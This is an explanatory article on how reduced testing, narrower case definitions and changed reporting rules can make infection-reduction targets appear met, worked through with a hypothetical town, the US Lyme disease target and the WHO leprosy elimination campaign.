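# How Changes in Testing and Surveillance Can Make a Health or Safety Target Appear Met

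## What does a count of cases or incidents measure?

A reduction target is a promise to lower a number by a stated percentage, or below a stated level, by a stated date. Governments, health agencies and employers set such targets for infections, injuries and accidents, and they usually judge success by an official count. In public health, producing that count is called surveillance. The World Health Organization's definition, which Oregon State University's *Surveillance* reproduces for students, lists tracking progress toward specified goals as one of the purposes of surveillance.

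An official count depends on how often the event happens and how hard people look for it. The count may fall because fewer people fell ill, but it may also fall because clinics ran fewer tests, an agency narrowed its definition of a case, or some doctors no longer had to send in reports. Anyone who sees only the count cannot tell which of these happened.

### From an infection to an official number

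In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people catch the same intestinal infection every year. Each infection must pass through several steps to appear in a national total. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks foodborne infections through a program called FoodNet, and CDC's *About FoodNet* shows these steps as a pyramid. Some people exposed to an organism become ill, some of those seek medical care, and some of those patients give a specimen. Laboratories test some of the specimens and find the organism in some of those. The confirmed cases then go to local or state health departments.

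A count also depends on the *case definition*, the written rule that says which findings count as a case. CDC's *Lesson 5*, part of an epidemiology course, notes that this rule may differ from the criteria a doctor uses to make a diagnosis. For listeriosis, a bacterial infection, the surveillance rule in the course requires a laboratory to isolate the bacterium from a normally sterile site such as blood or spinal fluid. If a doctor treats a patient for listeriosis on strong suspicion but without that result, the patient is not a confirmed case.

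The table follows the town's infected people through two years.

| Infected people who... | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| catch the infection | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| fall ill | 900 | 900 |
| seek care | 750 | 750 |
| give a sample that a laboratory tests | 500 | 375 |
| test positive | 460 | 345 |
| fit the case definition | 440 | 330 |
| enter the official record | 400 | 300 |

The only change between the two years was that doctors sent samples from two-thirds of the infected patients they saw in the first year and from half in the second. The numbers at every later step fell in proportion, so the official count fell by a quarter even though there was just as much illness in the town.

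*True incidence* is the number of new events that happen in a period, whether or not anyone records them: 1,000 in both years. The *reported count* is the number of events that someone finds, that fit the definition and that enter the official record: 400, then 300. The *detection fraction* is the share of true events that end up in the reported count, here 40% and then 30%. The three fit together simply:

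reported count = true incidence × detection fraction

The detection fraction is the product of the shares of cases that pass each step from infection to official report. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) give an example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and the authorities receive reports on 55% of those who do. About 30% of infections are therefore reported, and an analyst would have to multiply the reported count by roughly 3.4 to recover the number of infections. Because the shares are multiplied, the same proportional loss at any step has the same effect on the official count. A quarter fewer visits to the doctor, a quarter fewer tests or a quarter fewer completed forms would each reduce it by a quarter.

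The equation assumes that every recorded case is real. But some people test positive without having the infection, and *Challenges in the case-based surveillance of infectious diseases* (Eales, McCaw and Shearer, 2024) shows that the number of these false positives rises with the number of tests. The invented town has no false positives, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Injury and accident counts depend on similar steps. A worker gets hurt and tells a supervisor, and the employer logs the injury if it decides that the injury meets the recording rule.

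### Why the detection fraction moves

Gibbons and colleagues divide missed infections into under-ascertainment, where the infected person never reaches a clinic, and underreporting, where the person does reach one but the infection goes undiagnosed or unreported. People stay away because their symptoms are mild or absent, they cannot pay, they fear stigma, they lack legal status, or the clinic is too far. At the clinic, a tight budget can limit how many samples a doctor requests, and staff may not know which diseases they have to report. Gibbons and colleagues add that reporting is often more complete where the law requires it, and that people seek care and doctors order tests more readily in outbreak years, when a disease is in the news.

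Detection can also differ between groups in the same place. *Chapter 20* of CDC's manual on the surveillance of vaccine-preventable diseases discusses 39 rubella cases, 27 of them among women. Women may have caught rubella more often, but doctors may also have looked harder for it in women of childbearing age, because infection early in pregnancy can harm the child.

*Measurement intensity* is how much searching people do, such as the number of tests performed, people searched, sites covered or records reviewed. Most routine systems rely on *passive surveillance*, which waits for patients to seek care and for doctors and laboratories to send in reports. In *active case finding*, officials go out and search for cases. In a milder version, health officials regularly contact every clinic to ask for cases. According to CDC's *Chapter 18*, from the same manual, demonstration projects of this kind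 increased reporting of measles, rubella, salmonellosis and hepatitis, but the method generally costs too much for routine use. Searches therefore tend to expand and shrink with budgets, and the detection fraction can be expected to rise and fall with them.

A common check on changes in testing is *test positivity*, the share of tests that come back positive. Suppose the town's laboratories test 2,000 samples in the first year, most from patients whose similar symptoms have another cause, and 460 are positive. Positivity is 23%. In the second year they test 1,500 samples and 345 are positive, again 23%. When the count falls but positivity doesn't change, testing may have fallen while illness did not. This evidence is weak because positivity also depends on who gets tested and which other illnesses are circulating. In a simulation by Eales and colleagues of influenza and a COVID-19 epidemic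 with shared symptoms, influenza positivity peaked higher in the second wave than in the first, even though far fewer people caught influenza in the second.

Some targets use *prevalence*, the number of people who have a condition, or are registered as having it, at a given time. If the town's infection lasts two weeks, about 38 people have it on an average day. A drug that shortened the infection to one week would cut that to about 19. If the drug did not slow the spread, 1,000 people a year would still catch the infection, so the town could meet a target for prevalence without reducing incidence.

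### A steady fraction and an unknown one

The town's true incidence is known only because the town is hypothetical. In a real population, nobody can record the timing of every infection, and Eales and colleagues conclude that true incidence is never known. Researchers can estimate it by testing a random sample of the population, or by following a group of households, asking every week about symptoms and collecting samples from those who report any.

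Estimates of the detection fraction vary widely. For salmonella infection in the United Kingdom, Gibbons and colleagues list two community studies that imply about three and about five true cases for each reported one, and a third estimate, built up step by step from the pyramid, that implies 40. The detection fraction could therefore be above 30% or below 3%, depending on the estimate, though they suspect that the step-by-step method counts some cases twice. The fraction also varies with severity. For salmonella in the United States, one study in their review estimated about 10 true cases for each reported one among patients with bloody diarrhea and about 68 among those without. CDC's *Estimates*, a page on foodborne illness, says that setting public health goals requires periodic estimates of the total burden because diagnosis and reporting are incomplete.

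A count of cases can show a trend even when the fraction of infections it detects is unknown, as long as that fraction stays constant. If the town recorded 40% of infections every year, a 25% fall in the count would mean a 25% fall in infections, and the same would be true at 4%. This is why CDC can call passive reports incomplete and still find them useful for following trends. According to an older CDC surveillance document, reported data for a few diseases are an acceptable index over periods in which the reporting system has not changed markedly.

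### What a reduction target promises

A reduction target has four parts: the indicator, which is the number that has to fall; the baseline, which is its value at the start; the size of the fall, given as a percentage or a level to get below; and the deadline. Suppose the town council promises at the end of the first year to cut recorded infections by 25% within twelve months. The indicator is recorded infections, the baseline is 400, and the council needs 300 or fewer. Recorded infections fall to 300, so the council meets its target, even though 1,000 people caught the infection in both years.

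An unusually high baseline can exaggerate a decline, so the baseline needs as much scrutiny as the final figure. US health departments reported 16,342 measles cases in 1990 and, provisionally, 1,694 in 1992, a fall of about 90%. But they had reported only 1,030 in 1983. In its 1993 review, *Changes in Notifiable Disease Surveillance Data*, CDC judged the decline real but added that comparison with the unusually bad years before it had made it look larger.

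Incomplete detection also affects percentage targets and level targets differently. A percentage target compares two counts, so a steady detection fraction cancels out, and the error depends on how far the fraction has moved since the baseline. A level target uses only one count, so even a steady fraction can determine whether it is met. If the council had promised fewer than 350 recorded infections, a neighboring town with the same 1,000 infections and a constant detection fraction of 30% would have recorded 300 and met the target on the day of the announcement.

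### Three ways for the count to fall without fewer events

The first is less testing or searching, which can happen when doctors send fewer samples, as in the table, when a search team loses its funding, or when fewer people go to the clinic.

Changing the definition of a case can also lower the count. Suppose doctors test as many patients as before and 460 infected people test positive, but the health department now counts only patients who also had a fever. If 330 of them qualify and the department receives the usual share of reports, the recorded count is again 300.

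A change in the duty to report can also change the count. Suppose testing and the case definition stay the same and 440 people meet the definition, but the law no longer requires private doctors to notify the health department. The department then receives only 300 reports.

All three lower the detection fraction, provided that the true event stays fixed as "a person caught the infection." Otherwise, a new definition would seem to eliminate infections. A narrower definition can still be better if it excludes people who never had the disease. The resulting fall in the count then corrects the record, and it would be a mistake to count it as progress against the disease.

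The main subject here is reduced testing and surveillance, largely because it is the hardest of the three to notice. A new definition or law normally has a date that an analyst can mark on a chart, but testing can decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. CDC's 1993 review, which drew on discussions with 13 state health departments, named cuts in surveillance staff as one possible influence on reporting. CDC's *Lesson 5* lists causes of false changes in reported cases, including new reporting policies, new laboratory tests and the arrival of a new physician in town.

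A falling count can still reflect a real decline. The 1993 review began because reports of several diseases had dropped and the agency wanted to know whether health departments were passing on a smaller share of cases. After comparing state and national data and consulting its own disease programs, the agency concluded that measles, mumps and rubella had really declined, while changes in the hepatitis figures more likely reflected the availability and use of laboratory tests. It needed evidence from outside the counts to tell the two kinds of change apart.

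### When more looking hides progress

Better detection can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the town cleans up its water supply and true infections drop from 1,000 to 800. In the same year, the clinic gets a cheaper test and the detection fraction rises from 40% to 50%. The record shows 400 cases, the same as before, so the council appears to have achieved nothing. If the detection fraction rose to 60% instead, the record would show 480 cases, a 20% increase, even though 200 fewer people were infected.

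The hepatitis figures contained a rise of this sort. A new antibody test for hepatitis C could not distinguish a recent infection from an old one, and some people who tested positive without any sign of acute illness were counted as new acute cases. A change of definition can also cause such a rise. In 1993, a broader case definition for AIDS sharply increased the number of reported US cases.

Health officials usually treat an apparent increase in cases as real, and act on it, until someone shows otherwise, because their first duty is to protect the public. This is sensible because a missed outbreak can lead to deaths, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation. Applying the same caution to an apparent fall would mean treating it as unproven until someone had checked how much testing and surveillance took place in both years.

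## How large a drop in detection makes a missed target look met?

The hypothetical town appeared to meet its 25% target with no real progress because the share of infections it detected fell by a quarter, from 40% to 30%. If infections have fallen somewhat, a smaller drop in detection is enough.

The exact amount follows from simple division. The reported count is true incidence multiplied by the detection fraction, so the ratio of the final count to the baseline count is the change in infections multiplied by the change in detection. Written as a reduction:

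measured reduction = 1 − (1 − true reduction) × (new detection fraction ÷ old detection fraction)

Suppose infections in the town fall from 1,000 to 900, a true reduction of 10%, while the detection fraction falls from 40% to 33.3%. The town records 300 cases instead of 400, and the council announces a 25% reduction. Detection had to fall by only 17% to produce it. Rearranging the formula gives the drop in detection that closes the gap for any target:

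drop needed = (target − true reduction) ÷ (1 − true reduction)

| True change in infections | Drop in detection that makes a 25% target look met | Detection fraction, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| rise of 10% | 32% | 27.3% |
| no change | 25% | 30% |
| fall of 10% | 17% | 33.3% |
| fall of 20% | 6% | 37.5% |
| fall of 25% | none | 40% |

After a true fall of 20%, a 6% drop in detection is enough to make the target look met. Few surveillance systems could reveal a change that small, because estimates of the detection fraction vary so widely. A distant deadline also makes the drop harder to see. Over 13 years, a decline of only about 2.2% a year would reduce the detection fraction by a quarter.

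Better detection can hide a real reduction in infections. If infections fall by 25% while detection rises by 30%, the final count is 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.975 of the baseline, and the council can report a reduction of only 2.5%. If detection rises by a third, the count stays the same.

### The US target for Lyme disease

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people catch from tick bites. The *National Public Health Strategy to Prevent and Control Vector-Borne Diseases in People* (2024), from the US Department of Health and Human Services and CDC, sets a national goal of reducing "laboratory confirmed" cases by 25% from 2022 to 2035, but gives no baseline number beside the goal. The natural baseline is in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* (Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, 2024), which counted 62,551 reported cases in interim data for 2022. A 25%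 reduction would bring that to about 46,900.

The baseline year, 2022, was also the first year of a new case definition for Lyme disease. Before then, health departments had to collect clinical information on each patient, usually alongside a positive laboratory test. Departments in the states with the most Lyme disease could not keep up with this work. Several adopted their own shortcuts, and many cases never reached CDC. Since January 1, 2022, states with high incidence have reported cases on laboratory evidence alone, while states with low incidence still need clinical information.

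The 2022 count was 1.7 times the 2017–2019 average of 37,118. Kugeler and colleagues judge that the increase likely came from the new way of counting, and the state figures support this conclusion. Massachusetts reported an average of 144 cases a year under the old rule and 5,052 in 2022. New York's count rose from 4,345 to 16,798. Both states had changed their earlier surveillance to limit the workload, and together they account for more than two-thirds of the national increase. In Minnesota, the count rose by half over the 2017–2019 average, but the Minnesota Department of Health received almost the same number of laboratory reports in 2022 (3,148) as in 2021 (3,128).

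Elsewhere, counts fell in the year the definition changed. Delaware's fell from a 2017–2019 average of 590 to 298, and New Hampshire's from 1,506 to 1,085, so both states would have exceeded a 25% reduction target. Pennsylvania's fell by 19%. One possible reason for these declines is that laboratory reporting misses patients whom doctors diagnose from the typical rash before antibodies appear in the blood. The Pennsylvania Department of Health (2024) told doctors that its count no longer includes clinical reports.

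The table compares the national counts with the target. Its last column compares them with an estimate that 476,000 people a year may be diagnosed with and treated for Lyme disease. CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* gives this estimate, which is based on insurance claims. CDC warns that the estimate may be too high because billing codes do not always reflect a confirmed diagnosis.

| | Reported cases | Compared with 2022 | Share of 476,000 diagnoses |
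|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 average, old rule | 37,118 | −41% | 8% |
| Target for 2035 | about 46,900 | −25% | 10% |
| 2022, first year of new rule | 62,551 | baseline | 13% |
| 2023 | 89,468 | +43% | 19% |

If health departments went back to the old rule and their old practices, they could meet the target even with infections 26% above their 2017–2019 level. The 41% gap may slightly overstate the rule's effect. According to *Lyme Disease* (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's technical notes on the disease as a climate indicator, 23 jurisdictions may have sent incomplete data for 2019 because the pandemic took up their staff's time.

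No agency has announced a return to the old rule. CDC's page on the definition, updated in September 2026, lists changes in 1996, 2008, 2011, 2017 and 2022, and none since. Still, the definition changed three times in the 13 years up to 2022, so another change before 2035 is quite possible, and EPA concluded that analysts cannot correct the trend for such changes.

States could meet the target through a small drop in detection, by recording 10 of every 100 diagnosed patients instead of 13. The target requires about 15,600 fewer reported cases, which is roughly 3% of the diagnoses estimated from insurance claims.

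### What has happened to the count since 2022

So far, the number of reported Lyme disease cases has moved away from the target. CDC's *Nationally Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions, United States* lists 89,468 cases for 2023. For more recent years, CDC gives only a round figure of more than 80,000 reported cases a year. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Lyme Disease* lists 6,469 cases in the state for 2024, the highest count on record.

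Better detection under the same definition may explain some of the jump between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, health departments had trouble receiving or recognizing results from a newer type of Lyme test because laboratories had no standard electronic codes for it. The codes became available in early 2023. Pennsylvania's count then doubled, from 8,413 to 16,671, and Massachusetts's nearly doubled. If missing codes held down the 2022 count, the baseline is too low, and states have a harder target than HHS and CDC intended. From the 2023 level, the count would have to fall by 48% to reach the target of 46,900.

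Whether the states would meet the target under the old rule depends on what caused the jump. If infections stayed level in 2023 and only the reporting improved, the count would still be about 37,000, well under the target. If infections really rose by 43%, the count would be about 53,000, and the states would miss the target.

The current definition can also raise the count without any new decision. A state moves permanently into the high-incidence group after three years with at least 10 confirmed cases per 100,000 people, and can then report cases based on laboratory evidence alone. Michigan was still in the low-incidence group in 2023, when it had about 11 confirmed cases per 100,000. CBS News' *Lyme disease cases in Michigan jump to nearly 3,400 in 2025* reports 3,379 cases for 2025, against fewer than 2,300 in each of the three years before. If Michigan moves into the high-incidence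 group, its count could rise again even if the number of infected people stays the same.

It is also unclear what the target counts. On May 29, 2026, HHS reaffirmed the goal of 25% fewer "Lyme disease cases" but left out the words "laboratory confirmed." *HHS announces plan to reduce, better treat Lyme disease, alpha-gal syndrome*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, described the goal as a reduction in diagnoses. If the target counted diagnoses, the baseline would be nearer 476,000 than 62,551. Taking "confirmed" literally would exclude all cases from high-incidence states, which now report them as "probable." Only 3,530 of the 89,468 cases in 2023 were labeled "confirmed."

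HHS is also funding a $10 million prize for faster and more accurate Lyme tests. Patients would benefit, but if the new tests raised detection by 30%, a true 25% fall in infections would lower the case count only from 62,551 to about 61,000.

### Why halving the tests does not halve the cases

The formula uses the detection fraction, but officials usually know only the number of tests. Using the number of tests instead assumes that half as many tests will find half as many cases, which would be true if doctors chose patients to test at random.

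Doctors generally start by testing the patients who are most likely to be infected. Suppose that, of the 460 infections the town's laboratories found in 2,000 samples, 350 were in the 1,000 patients with the most typical symptoms and 110 were in the other 1,000. If a budget cut halves the number of tests and doctors stop testing the second group, the laboratories still find 350 infections. The count falls by 24%, about as much as if doctors had stopped testing a quarter of the patients at random. Test positivity rises from 23% to 35%, which an observer could mistake for a worsening epidemic. The count could also fall by a larger percentage than testing does, for instance if the budget cut closed the one clinic in the worst-affected district.

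Connecticut's Lyme disease records show the same diminishing returns as the number of reports to the health department changes. From 1998 through 2002, the state required laboratories to report every positive or equivocal Lyme result, and state staff then wrote to the patient's doctor for clinical details. *Effect of Surveillance Method on Reported Characteristics of Lyme Disease, Connecticut, 1996–2007* (Ertel, Nelson and Cartter, 2012) compared the years with and without this requirement.

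| Year | Change in the duty to report | Change in reports | Change in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | all laboratories must report | +80% | +49% |
| 2003 | duty ended | −82% | −70% |
| 2007 | duty returned for laboratories with electronic reporting | +228% | +71% |

The number of cases changed less than the number of reports each time. Fewer than a quarter of the mandatory laboratory reports turned out to be cases, compared with nearly two-thirds of doctors' reports. Some of that difference arose because the department never received clinical details for about 40% of the laboratory reports. Even so, ending mandatory laboratory reporting cut recorded cases by almost three times as much as a 25% target requires. Ertel and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to the surveillance method, but allow that the true number of infections may also have changed somewhat.

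Multiplying the shares that pass each step also becomes unreliable when a change at one step affects the others. When laboratories in Connecticut stopped reporting in 2003, doctors' own reports also fell, by 38%. Ertel and colleagues suggest that the department's letters had been reminding doctors to report. An analyst who removed only the laboratory reports from the calculation would have underestimated the fall.

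### False positives and small numbers

False positives also make the formula less accurate, especially when few of the people tested have the disease. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 people, of whom 1% are infected. The test detects 90% of infected people and gives a false positive for 1% of the others, so the laboratory reports 90 real cases and 99 false ones, 189 in all. If the number of infected people falls by 25%, the laboratory reports about 68 real cases and 99 false ones, so reported cases fall by only about 12%.

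If the infection disappeared, 10,000 tests would still produce 100 false positives. A council that had promised fewer than 50 cases would miss its target even after ending the disease, unless it also cut the number of tests below 5,000. False positives matter much less when the disease is common. If 30% of the people tested were infected, the laboratory would report 2,700 real cases and only 70 false ones.

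Old infections have a similar effect on Lyme counts. Antibodies can remain in the blood for months or years after treatment. If a doctor orders a Lyme test for a patient whose present illness has another cause, the laboratory may correctly find antibodies from an old infection, and a high-incidence state will count a new case. This may be one reason recorded incidence roughly doubled among people aged 65 and over in 2022 but rose by only 11.5% among children aged 5 to 9. Other possible reasons, according to Kugeler and colleagues, are that doctors test older patients more often and that more of those patients have disease that has spread through the body. Scientific American's *Spike in Lyme Disease Cases Reflects More Accurate Surveillance* reports that CDC expects old infections to make up only a small fraction of the total.

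Small counts also vary by chance. New Mexico reported an average of four Lyme cases a year in 2017–2019 and three in 2022, a 25% reduction from one fewer case. If cases occur independently, a place that averages four a year will record three or fewer in about 43% of years, even if risk and detection do not change. With an average of 16, it will record 12 or fewer in about one year in five. With an average of 400, a 25% fall by chance alone is practically impossible. Chance therefore hardly matters for the national Lyme target, but it would matter much more if HHS asked each low-incidence state to meet the target separately.

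### A decline that came from one group of doctors

Doctors in Massachusetts once produced an apparent fall in Lyme disease of much more than 25% in a system designed to track the disease automatically. Sljivo, Klompas and colleagues (2025), in *Lyme Disease Incidence in Massachusetts, 2012-2024*, used electronic health records from five groups of medical practices that care for about 30% of the state's population. Their software counted a patient as a case if the patient had either a Lyme diagnosis and a prescription for at least seven days of antibiotics, or a positive confirmatory test.

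Recorded incidence fell from 211 cases per 100,000 patients in 2012 to 86 in 2024, a drop of 59%. The decline came from the largest of the five groups, where the rate rose to 412 in 2014 and then fell to 147 in 2024. The combined rate in the other four groups was far lower and stayed about the same.

Laboratories usually test for Lyme disease in two stages, a screening test and then a confirmatory one. Until 2015, doctors in the largest group saw "positive" when a patient's screening test was positive, and many prescribed antibiotics without waiting for confirmation. From 2015 they saw "WesternToFollow" instead, a reference to the Western blot, the confirmatory test. The change was meant to discourage early prescriptions, and it seems to have worked. Among the group's patients treated for Lyme disease, the share with no positive confirmatory test fell from 72% in 2012 to 40% in 2024. The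 rate of positive confirmatory tests stayed stable from 2014 to 2024.

The decline therefore probably came from a change in diagnosis and prescribing, though Sljivo and colleagues did not review individual medical records or interview the doctors. The change was arguably an improvement, since fewer patients took antibiotics based on a screening test alone. But an official who had promised 25% fewer Lyme cases and looked only at the combined rate could have claimed a reduction more than twice as large as promised.

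### One count, two unknowns

Each annual count depends on both true incidence and the fraction of cases detected, so an analyst can't tell from the count alone which one changed. Suppose states report about 46,900 Lyme cases in 2035, 25% fewer than in 2022. Infections may have fallen by 25% while detection held steady, or stayed level while detection fell by 25%. They may also have risen by 10% while detection fell by 32%, or fallen by 40% while detection rose by 25%.

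A longer series does not solve the problem, because each extra year adds one count but two unknowns, the number of infections and the share of them detected. The 14 annual counts from 2022 to 2035 will therefore depend on 28 unknowns. To estimate the number of infections from the counts, an analyst has to assume that detection stayed constant or use a second source of data, as Sljivo and colleagues did with the confirmatory tests.

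## How was leprosy declared eliminated while new cases kept appearing?

In 1991 the World Health Assembly, which sets policy for the World Health Organization (WHO), resolved to "eliminate leprosy as a public health problem" by 2000. WHO announced in May 2001 that the world had reached this goal. Yet health services registered 719,330 new leprosy patients in 2000, slightly more than in a typical year since 1985.

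The leprosy target applied to prevalence, unlike the Lyme disease target. Prevalence here meant the number of patients registered for treatment at one moment, so meeting the target depended partly on how long each patient stayed on the register.

Leprosy is an infection with a slow-growing bacterium that damages the skin and nerves. Patients who lose feeling in their hands and feet injure themselves without noticing, which can leave lasting deformities. The disease usually takes 2 to 10 years to develop after infection, and symptoms can take up to 20 years to appear (Smith, Aerts and colleagues, 2017, *Multidrug therapy for leprosy*). Even if the infection stopped spreading today, doctors would keep finding new patients for many years.

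### How shorter treatment lowers prevalence

The resolution defined elimination as a prevalence below one case per 10,000 people, on the hypothesis that leprosy would stop spreading below that level. Lockwood and Suneetha (2005), in *Leprosy*, note that a technical forum of the International Leprosy Association found little evidence for this hypothesis.

To measure prevalence, each country counted the patients on treatment on December 31. Patients joined the register at diagnosis and left it when treatment ended, so:

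registered prevalence ≈ new cases per year × length of treatment in years

The table applies this to a country that finds one new case per 10,000 people every year.

| Treatment | Length | Registered patients per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dapsone alone, before 1982 | 4–10 years, sometimes for life | 4–10 or more |
| Several drugs, severe form, until 1998 | 24 months | 2 |
| Several drugs, severe form, from 1998 | 12 months | 1 |
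| Several drugs, mild form, from 1982 | 6 months | 0.5 |

After the leprosy bacterium began to resist dapsone, the standard antibiotic, WHO introduced a combination of two or three drugs in 1982. Treatment lasted six months for patients with up to five skin lesions and 24 months for patients with more. In 1998 WHO cut the longer course to 12 months. If half of all new patients were in each group, the average course would have fallen from 15 months to 9, and prevalence would have fallen by 40% with no change in the number of people falling ill.

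The date of the count also mattered. A patient who started a six-month course in March finished in September and did not appear in any year-end figure. Patients with a single skin lesion who received a one-dose treatment did not appear either.

Diana Lockwood, a leprosy specialist in London, followed the campaign in several papers. The first, *Leprosy elimination* (2002), reports that countries had 5 million patients on their registers in 1985 but only 0.7 million by 2001. New cases stayed at roughly 600,000 to 700,000 a year until 2000. Dividing registered patients by new cases per year gives the average time a patient stayed on the register, which fell from seven or eight years in 1985 to about one year by 2001. This shorter time on the register accounts for almost all of the decline in registered patients.

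Lockwood attributed the decline almost entirely to a new definition of a case, which excluded patients with lasting nerve damage or disability once they had finished treatment. Smith and colleagues attributed it to shorter courses of treatment and the spread of the new drugs to every registered patient. The two explanations overlap, since countries could remove patients from the register so soon only because a short course now cured the infection.

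The world narrowly met the target. By Smith and colleagues' figures, 597,232 patients were on the register in 2000, and the limit for a world population of about 6.1 billion was 610,000. With more than 700,000 new patients a year, extending treatment by an average of one month would have added about 60,000 names, enough for WHO to miss its target. The global figure also averaged countries where leprosy was common with countries that had almost none. India still had 5.2 registered patients per 10,000 people, and 14 other countries were above the target rate.

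The shorter treatment still greatly benefited patients. Over 20 years, more than 16 million people received the combined drugs. WHO estimated in 1995 that the drugs had already prevented one to two million disabilities. Lockwood objected that WHO had halved the longer course despite evidence that patients with the most bacteria relapse more often. Countries reported only 1,312 relapses in 2015, which suggests that relapse is rare, although that figure includes only those that clinics noticed.

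WHO had also hoped that curing patients would reduce transmission. The number of new cases gave no sign of this by 2000, but leprosy develops so slowly that any effect would have taken years to appear.

### India's second deadline

For decades, India had actively searched for leprosy. The Press Information Bureau's *Leprosy in India* (2025), a government account, describes health workers who each covered 25,000 people, going house to house and completing a round every two years. At first, the elimination target led to even more searching. Lockwood, Shetty and Penna (2014), in *Hazards of setting targets to eliminate disease*, report that five campaigns in the late 1990s found a million new patients. In the state of Orissa, a single week in 1998 produced 62,804 confirmed cases. India's rate of new cases peaked at 8.9 per 10,000 in 1999, and the country missed the 2000 target. WHO moved the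 deadline to 2005.

Treatment did not get shorter again before 2005. India therefore had to put fewer people on the register or take them off more promptly.

In 2004 the government moved leprosy work from specialist teams into general clinics, which mostly waited for patients to come forward. In January 2005, managers of national leprosy programs met in Kathmandu, Nepal. According to Lockwood and colleagues, WHO issued directives there to reduce prevalence. Health workers were to stop all active searches and stop examining the households of known patients. They were not to register patients with a single skin lesion. They could treat a new patient only after local authorities had confirmed the diagnosis, and they had to delete each patient's name from the register as soon as the patient received the last dose.

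Some of these rules had good reasons behind them. Checking diagnoses prevents mistakes, and a patient who has finished treatment no longer meets the definition of a case. Ending household checks is much harder to justify, because people who live with a patient have the highest risk of infection.

Accounts of the order to stop searching differ. *Leprosy trends at a tertiary care hospital in Mumbai, India* (Muthuvel, Isaakidis and colleagues, 2016) attributes the order to the Indian government and dates it to 2006, after the country had met the target. But the article it cites for the order was published in 2005, so the order probably came before the declaration.

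In May 2005, Mudur's *Doctors accuse India of massaging leprosy figures*, a news article in the British Medical Journal, reported that some public health specialists expected India to meet the target only through "artful manipulation" of the definition of leprosy.

India's prevalence fell 65%, from 2.4 per 10,000 in March 2004 to 0.84 in March 2006. The government announced on January 30, 2006, that it had eliminated leprosy as a public health problem, and it dates the elimination to December 2005. New cases had also fallen steeply. Lockwood and colleagues put the fall at 75% between 2003 and 2005, but their timeline of events gives 25% a year from 2002, which would be 58% over three years.

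According to Lockwood and colleagues, Brazil's 2004 leprosy count left out patients diagnosed from October to December because clinics had not yet registered them. The total was 38,423 instead of about 51,000, and Brazil claimed elimination until officials added the missing patients. Clinics then ran short of drugs because the low count had determined how much medicine they received.

Countries did not all change their rules in the same direction. Fine (2007), in *Leprosy*, notes that some treated patients for longer than WHO advised, which raised their prevalence. His main complaint was that nobody could tell what had happened to the disease, because countries had so often changed definitions, search methods and registration rules without publishing the changes alongside the figures.

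### Why new cases fell after 2001

The number of new cases depends on how hard health workers look for them, not on the length of treatment. *The Missing Millions* (Smith, van Brakel and colleagues, 2015) examined the worldwide total of new cases, which fell by more than 60% between 2001 and 2005.

They compared this fall with a computer model of how leprosy spreads. In a favorable scenario, in which infants receive a tuberculosis vaccine that also partly protects against leprosy, the model predicts a decline of about 4.4% a year. At that rate, new cases would fall by 16% in four years and by 60% in about 20 years. If the model is right, the detection fraction must have dropped by about half between 2001 and 2005.

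Smith and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **The disease really declined.** They found so sudden a fall biologically implausible, because leprosy takes years to develop and doctors were still diagnosing many children, who must have caught it fairly recently.
- **Doctors had diagnosed too many people before 2001.** This could explain part of the peak between 1996 and 2001, when health workers ran intensive campaigns. But the totals had been stable from 1985 to 1996, and overdiagnosis is unlikely to have continued at the same level for so long.
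- **Health workers were looking less.** They thought this the most probable explanation. After the declarations of elimination, countries cut back searches, training and public information, and many then reported longer delays in diagnosis and more disability among new patients.

Researchers used a model to project the trend in cases from before 2000 forward, then subtracted the cases that countries reported. They estimated that health services had missed more than 2.6 million patients between 2000 and 2012, and expected the total to exceed 4 million by 2020.

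This estimate depends heavily on the starting level. If there were 650,000 new cases in 2000, a decline of 4.4% a year would leave about 380,000 in 2012. Countries reported roughly 230,000, so about 150,000 people would be missing from that year's count. The gap would shrink by half if a fifth of the diagnoses before 2001 had been wrong, and disappear if two-fifths had been.

The campaigns may also have found patients sooner. Someone diagnosed in 1998 could not be counted as a new patient in 2002, so the count would have dropped for a while even if clinics worked as hard as before. But this effect should have faded within a few years, and the worldwide total stayed near 250,000 for more than a decade.

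The choice of model also makes a large difference. Blok, De Vlas and Richardus (2015), in *Global elimination of leprosy by 2020*, used another model and predicted a decline of 10.5% a year in India from 2015. If new cases worldwide had fallen that fast from 2000, there would have been only about 170,000 in 2012, fewer than countries reported. Even at this rate, cases would have fallen by only 36% in four years, well short of 60%. The predicted rate is also poor evidence of a real decline, because the researchers fitted their model to India's reported cases, including the steep drop. They acknowledge that their predictions therefore also omit the missing patients.

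Surveys provide more direct evidence because health workers go out and examine people. In 2007, independent surveys in the Indian state of Maharashtra found between 3 and 9.5 cases per 10,000 people. In 2010, a national survey covered 15 million people and found 2,177 cases. After weighting the sample to represent the country, the researchers estimated about 2.5 cases per 10,000. India officially reported 127,509 new cases in 2011, or about 1 per 10,000. Lockwood and colleagues concluded that official figures might be missing up to half of India's cases.

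The comparison probably overstates the number of patients missed each year, because one survey can find people who have been ill for several years. It still shows that many people with leprosy were not on the register. The government had not published the survey's results four years later.

### Patients diagnosed too late

The condition of new patients offers a separate check on the counts. Leprosy damages nerves gradually, so a patient with a visible deformity at diagnosis has usually been ill for a long time. Doctors call such deformity grade 2 disability. In 2005, before India's figures rose, Lockwood and Suneetha proposed monitoring grade 2 disability as a sign of late diagnosis when leprosy work moved into general clinics.

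During the years of house-to-house searches, the share of new leprosy patients in India with visible disability fell from 20% in 1981 to 1.5% in 2004. It then rose from 1.87% in 2005 to 4.61% in 2015, according to *A comparison of three types of targeted, community-based methods* (Govindasamy, John and colleagues, 2021).

The share of new patients with disabilities can rise even if no more patients are waiting too long. If clinics stop recording mild cases, severe ones make up more of the total. The share can also rise when leprosy is becoming rarer, because a larger proportion of the remaining patients fell ill years ago. In both cases, however, the number of new patients with disabilities should stay the same or fall.

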